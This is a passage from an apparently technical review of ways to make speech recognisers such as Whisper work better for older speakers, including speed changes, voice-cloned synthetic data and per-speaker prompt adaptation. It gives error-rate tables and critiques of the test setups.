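The simplest method is to add copies of each recording, played slightly faster and slower. Patel and Scharenborg (2023), in *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias*, used 90% and 110% of the original speed, which turns one hour of speech into about three. Changing the speed also changes the pitch. At 90%, a speech sound that lasted 90 milliseconds lasts 100, and a voice at 200 Hz drops to 180 Hz.

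Slowing speech this way comes close to reproducing some of the differences that Vipperla measured between younger and older men in the US Supreme Court. Slowing the younger men's speech to 90% would lengthen their average speech sound from 81.0 to 90.0 milliseconds and lower their pitch from 143.9 to 129.5 Hz. The older men's averages were 90.8 milliseconds and 128.0 Hz. But the method stretches every sound and pause by the same proportion, so it can't add hesitations or make consonants less precise.

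Two related methods each change only one property of speech. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) explains that time stretching makes speech slower or faster without changing its pitch. Vocal-tract perturbation stretches or squeezes the frequency scale to imitate a shorter or longer throat and mouth.

In *Development of the CUHK Elderly Speech Recognition System for Neurocognitive Disorder Detection*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2021) changed the speed of recordings in DementiaBank's Pitt corpus, in which clinical investigators interview older people, many of them with dementia. Removing long silences left just under 16 hours of training speech. They made three versions of the older participants' speech and five of the investigators', choosing the investigators' speeds to match those of different participants. Some of these versions were slower than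 the original and others faster, because not all the older people spoke slowly.

The result was about 59 hours of training speech. The word error rate fell from 36.3% to 33.4% for participants and investigators together, and from 39.0% to 37.0% for 48 older people describing a picture. Removing the silences had lowered the error rate for those 48 people more, from 44.9% to 39.0%. However, Ye and colleagues located the silences by matching the audio to the correct transcripts, which a voice assistant wouldn't have.

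Patel and Scharenborg combined speed changes with masking and vocal-tract normalisation. Their masking works like the frequency masking used for the "OK Aura" detector, but also blanks out random stretches of time. Vocal-tract normalisation is meant to remove a difference between speakers instead of adding variety. A program estimates one number between 0.8 and 1.2 for each recording and uses it to rescale the frequencies as if everyone had a throat and mouth of the same length. It learns to do this from sound alone, without transcripts.

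The table gives word error rates for a recogniser trained on adults from the Spoken Dutch Corpus and tested on teenagers and people aged 65 and over from JASMIN.

| Technique | Older: reading | Older: conversation | Teenagers: reading | Teenagers: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 41.8% | 22.1% | 40.1% |
| Speed changes | 27.2% | 41.2% | 20.5% | 35.4% |
| Speed changes and masking | 26.0% | 38.0% | 18.8% | 27.8% |
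| Normalisation only | 27.2% | 41.5% | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| All three | 24.1% | 35.4% | 17.9% | 27.4% |

Together, the techniques cut recognition errors for older speakers by about 15% in relative terms. A normaliser trained on JASMIN instead of the adult corpus did slightly better on older people's read speech (23.7%) but worse on their conversation (36.4%).

Teenagers gained more than older people, so the age gap in conversation grew from 1.7 to 8.0 percentage points, while the gap in reading hardly changed. Older people's conversations still had a higher error rate than adults' telephone conversations from the Spoken Dutch Corpus, but that gap shrank from 17.9 to 15.2 points. As with fine-tuning, whether the system became fairer depends on which group older people are compared with.

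Normalisation alone did little for older speakers. That would make sense if ageing affects articulation and timing more than it changes the length of the throat and mouth. Patel and Scharenborg suggest that older adults differ from other adults mainly in speaking style.

Adding more altered copies doesn't help indefinitely. *Investigation of Data Augmentation Techniques for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that changing the speed of recordings worked better than the other methods it compared, but that training with four altered speeds gave better results than training with six. The best combination of altered typical and disordered speech reduced the error rate by 2.9 points (9.3% relative).

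### Training one network against another

A more elaborate method tries to learn what separates typical speech from impaired speech. Researchers have used it for dysarthria, a group of conditions in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear. *Enhancing Pre-trained ASR System Fine-tuning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Find recordings of a typical speaker and a speaker with dysarthria saying the same words.
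2. Change the speed of the typical recording so that both have the same length.
3. Train one network to alter the typical recording, and a second to tell the altered recordings from real dysarthric ones. As the second gets better at spotting the difference, the first has to produce closer imitations.
4. Use the first network to convert more typical speech into speech resembling that of the person with dysarthria, and add it to the training data.

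Adversarial methods can reproduce details that a uniform change of speed misses. On DementiaBank, they have reduced the word error rate by up to 3.0 points more than speed changes, a further relative reduction of 6.4%.

The need for matched recordings is a serious limitation. They are easy to get when everyone reads the same list of words, but two people rarely say the same sentences in conversation. Each network also imitates one particular person, so with few older speakers to imitate, the networks can produce many hours of speech that still represent only a few ways of ageing.

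### Writing new sentences and synthesising them

Altered recordings contain no new words. In *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to add new sentences as well as new sound, using recordings of people aged 70 and over.

For each transcript, the language model GPT-5 wrote a related sentence of 3 to 20 words, in wording that older people often use. A voice-cloning program turned the sentence into speech in the voice of one of up to eight older people. The researchers then fine-tuned Whisper on the real and synthetic recordings together.

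The English recordings were about 13 hours of Common Voice, and the Korean ones came from the read-aloud sentences in VOTE400. The next table shows Whisper large-v3's word error rates for English and character error rates for Korean.

| Method | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Speed changes | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Masking | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Synthetic speech without rewritten sentences | 3.1% | 4.5% |
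| Synthetic speech with ordinary rewritten sentences | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Synthetic speech with sentences in an older style | 2.2% | 2.9% |

In English, synthetic speech accounted for 1.0 of the 1.9 points of improvement, rewriting the sentences for 0.4, and the older style for 0.5. In Korean, the same steps contributed 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6 points. Adding masking to the full method lowered the error rates to 2.1% in English and 2.7% in Korean.

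Training with as many synthetic recordings as real ones also lowered the English error rate of the small version of Whisper from 5.8% to 3.6%, below the large version's baseline of 4.1%. This could be useful on devices with little computing power.

Mixing women's and men's voices also helped. In a separate comparison, English error rates were 3.4% when all eight cloned voices were women's, 3.2% when all were men's and 2.7% with four of each. It is harder to tell how many voices a developer needs, because Lee and colleagues increased the number of voices and the amount of synthetic speech together.

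These relative reductions are large, but the tests have several weaknesses. The English test set has only 299 sentences, or about half an hour of speech. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test speakers out of the training data, and many Common Voice contributors record dozens of clips, so some speakers may appear in both. They also don't make clear whether they fine-tuned the baseline on the real recordings. If they didn't, some of the improvement over the baseline comes from those recordings, though the comparison with masking and speed changes would be less affected.

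The Korean test has other problems. VOTE400's readers recorded only 7,832 different sentences, so a random split of the 100,000 recordings would put most test sentences in the training set too. Lee and colleagues also give the total length as 10 hours, which would make the average recording about a third of a second long. They report two different word error rates, 5.2% and 6.1%, for what seems to be the same setting.

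It is also unclear why the older style helped. People in both tests read sentences from a prompt, so the recordings don't show how they would have phrased things themselves. The new sentences may have helped just by adding variety. Some were stereotyped. GPT-5 tended to change "children" to "grandchildren" and sometimes began with "Back in my day". Training data full of such sentences would badly represent older people like those in Wolters and colleagues' factual group.

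The benefit was much smaller in a Japanese experiment that separated training and test speakers more cleanly. For *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition Model for Super-Elderly Voice Using Speech Synthesis Model*, Uematsu, Leow and colleagues (2025) trained a synthesiser on just 20 minutes of speech from 14 people in the EARS corpus, whose speakers are 70 to 99 years old. They used it to generate about eight hours of speech from 3,584 newspaper sentences. They then fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 and tested it on 11.5 hours of real speech from the other 109 people in the corpus.

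After training on the real 20 minutes, Whisper had a character error rate of 10.03%. Adding nearly 25 times as much synthetic speech lowered the rate to 9.72%, a relative reduction of 3%, or about three fewer errors per 1,000 characters. A second synthesiser gave the same average.

The Japanese results may differ from the Korean and English ones partly because the two teams trained Whisper differently. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, was 100 times lower in the Japanese experiment. The synthesiser also had very few real voices to learn from. Uematsu and colleagues noticed that its speech had the weaker high frequencies of older voices but was sometimes too fast, with too few pauses.

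### What synthetic voices leave out

A synthetic voice can sound old or young without containing the features that make real speech hard to recognise. Tay and colleagues tested this for children's voices while building WildASR. They used a synthesiser to read transcripts of real English recordings of children in a child's voice. Whisper Large V3 had a word error rate of 21.7% on the real recordings and 3.7% on the synthetic ones.

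The words were identical, so vocabulary can't explain the difference. The synthetic recordings had roughly the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady articulation. They may also have had less background noise. A developer who tested only on the synthetic speech would have missed more than four fifths of the errors.

Tay and colleagues report this comparison only for children, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Uematsu and colleagues repeated it with older voices. WildASR's English recordings of older people would be a poor choice for this test, because Whisper already makes almost no errors on the real ones. WildASR's Chinese recordings are much harder, so a difference would be easier to detect.

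There is reason to expect a similar problem with older speakers, because they also pause more and articulate less precisely, and the Japanese synthesiser missed some of their pauses. Some synthesisers can't reliably produce an old-sounding voice at all. *Beyond Controllability* (2026) tested seven that work from a written description of the voice. When asked for an older voice, four of them produced one less often than chance. Cloning a real older person's voice, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids the need for a description, but a clone can still speak too smoothly.

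Synthetic speech may still be useful for training, despite the result for children. Both studies of older voices found an improvement when they tested on real recordings. But if most synthetic examples are easy to transcribe, a recogniser may learn new words and voices from them without learning much about the speech it gets wrong.

Comparing the kinds of errors would help show whether that is so. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) compares recognition errors on real and synthetic dysarthric speech, sound by sound. The recogniser confused similar pairs of sounds in both, although the error rates didn't match exactly. If a recogniser often mistakes an 85-year-old's "bad" for "bed", a useful clone of that person's voice should cause the same mistake about as often.

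### Adapting to the person who is speaking

People age in different ways, so a recogniser might do better by adjusting to each speaker than by learning one average older voice. The Supreme Court study did this with about 300 utterances from each justice. Two recent methods are designed to adapt to a new speaker while that person is talking.

Both use speaker prompts, which are short series of numbers that the system feeds into the recogniser along with the sound. They differ from the written prompts people give a chatbot. The numbers change how the recogniser processes the recording, much as a few words of context can help a human listener.

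The slow way to make such a prompt is to transcribe the person's recordings once, treat the transcripts as correct, and adjust the prompt so that the recogniser's output matches them more closely. In tests, this took about four seconds of computing for every second of speech, which is too slow for a conversation.

Deng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MOPSA*, do most of the work in advance. They first learn a prompt for each person in the training data. A clustering program then groups similar prompts and reduces them to 50 typical ones. When a new person speaks, a small network called a router gives each typical prompt a weight, and the system adds them together:

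speaker prompt = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*E*₅₀

Each *E* is a typical prompt and each *w* is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If a new voice falls between two clusters, their prompts might get weights of 0.7 and 0.3. After a small further adjustment, the prompt goes to Whisper. MOPSA makes one prompt for the half of Whisper that processes sound and another for the half that writes text, because older speakers can also differ in how they repeat themselves and build sentences.

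The newer method, from *Decoding while Adapting* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), combines the person's last three utterances and the recogniser's transcripts of them with the sound of the current utterance. One network links the sound to the text, and another compresses the result into a fixed-length prompt. Whisper uses this prompt to transcribe the current utterance, and the new transcript becomes part of the history for the next one.

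The researchers tested both methods on DementiaBank and on JCCOCC MoCA, a collection of Cantonese interviews that assess cognitive impairment. None of the older people in the tests were in the training data. The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Cantonese.

| Version of Whisper-medium | English, all speakers | English, older people describing a picture | Cantonese | Seconds of computing per second of speech |
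|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 28.0% | Not stated | 93.6% | Not stated |
| Fine-tuned on the corpus | 20.4% | 20.7% | 27.2% | 0.24 |
| With MOPSA | 19.6% | 19.1% | 25.8% | 0.27 |
| With earlier audio and text | 19.8% | 19.7% | 26.0% | 0.42 |
| With the slow method | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.7% | 4.13 |

Both fast methods reduced errors by small but statistically significant amounts and came close to the slow one. MOPSA lowered the English error rate by 0.86 points, or about one error in 116 words, and the Cantonese rate by 1.47 points. The newer method lowered these rates by 0.61 and 1.22 points. Fine-tuning on the corpus had already lowered the same rates by 7.6 and 66.3 points.

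Adaptation also did little to close the gap between the older participants and the younger investigators who interviewed them. In the larger part of the English test, MOPSA reduced this gap from 16.0 to 15.1 points. Recognition of the investigators' speech improved slightly as well.

The newer method is slower than MOPSA and slightly less accurate overall. It adds a prompt only to the half of Whisper that processes sound. When MOPSA does the same, its error rates are 19.9% in English and 26.6% in Cantonese, so the earlier speech and text seem to have helped in Cantonese. When the newer method used sound alone, without the earlier text, its error rates were 20.2% in English and 26.8% in Cantonese.

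One risk of relying on earlier text is that the system had correct transcripts of the earlier utterances during training, but in use it has only its own. If it has just misunderstood someone three times, it has three wrong transcripts to adapt to. Deng and colleagues report only average results, so it is unclear whether speakers with the most recognition errors gained as much as the others.

### The same few corpora

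Ye and colleagues, both papers by Deng and colleagues, and the adversarial experiments on older speakers all use DementiaBank's Pitt corpus. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the four studies used separate data. The English test set has two parts, but Ye and colleagues explain that these contain the same people doing different tasks. Together, the parts contain less than two hours of speech from 48 older participants.

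Repeated use of one test set can also make methods look better than they are. Deng and colleagues compared different prompt lengths and numbers of clusters on these recordings, then reported their main results with the settings that did best. With training otherwise unchanged, using 25 or 150 typical prompts instead of 50 raised the error rate by about 0.26 points, roughly 30% of MOPSA's total gain in English.

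Dementia assessments are also an unusual setting because everyone does similar tasks, so a recogniser can learn the likely words along with the voices. In the *MOPSA* experiments, the prompts for Whisper's decoder, which writes the text, were more closely related to whether a person had Alzheimer's disease than the prompts for its encoder, which processes the sound. Some of the apparent adaptation to older speech may therefore be adaptation to dementia. A stored prompt could also reveal something about a user's health.

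After the first step of Ye and colleagues' work, all these English results also come from recordings with the long silences removed. Ye and colleagues cut silences of more than 200 milliseconds from the beginning and end of each utterance and split utterances at pauses longer than a second, and Deng and colleagues tested on the same shortened recordings. An assistant at home would have to handle those pauses, during which a recogniser may invent text or a device may stop listening too soon.
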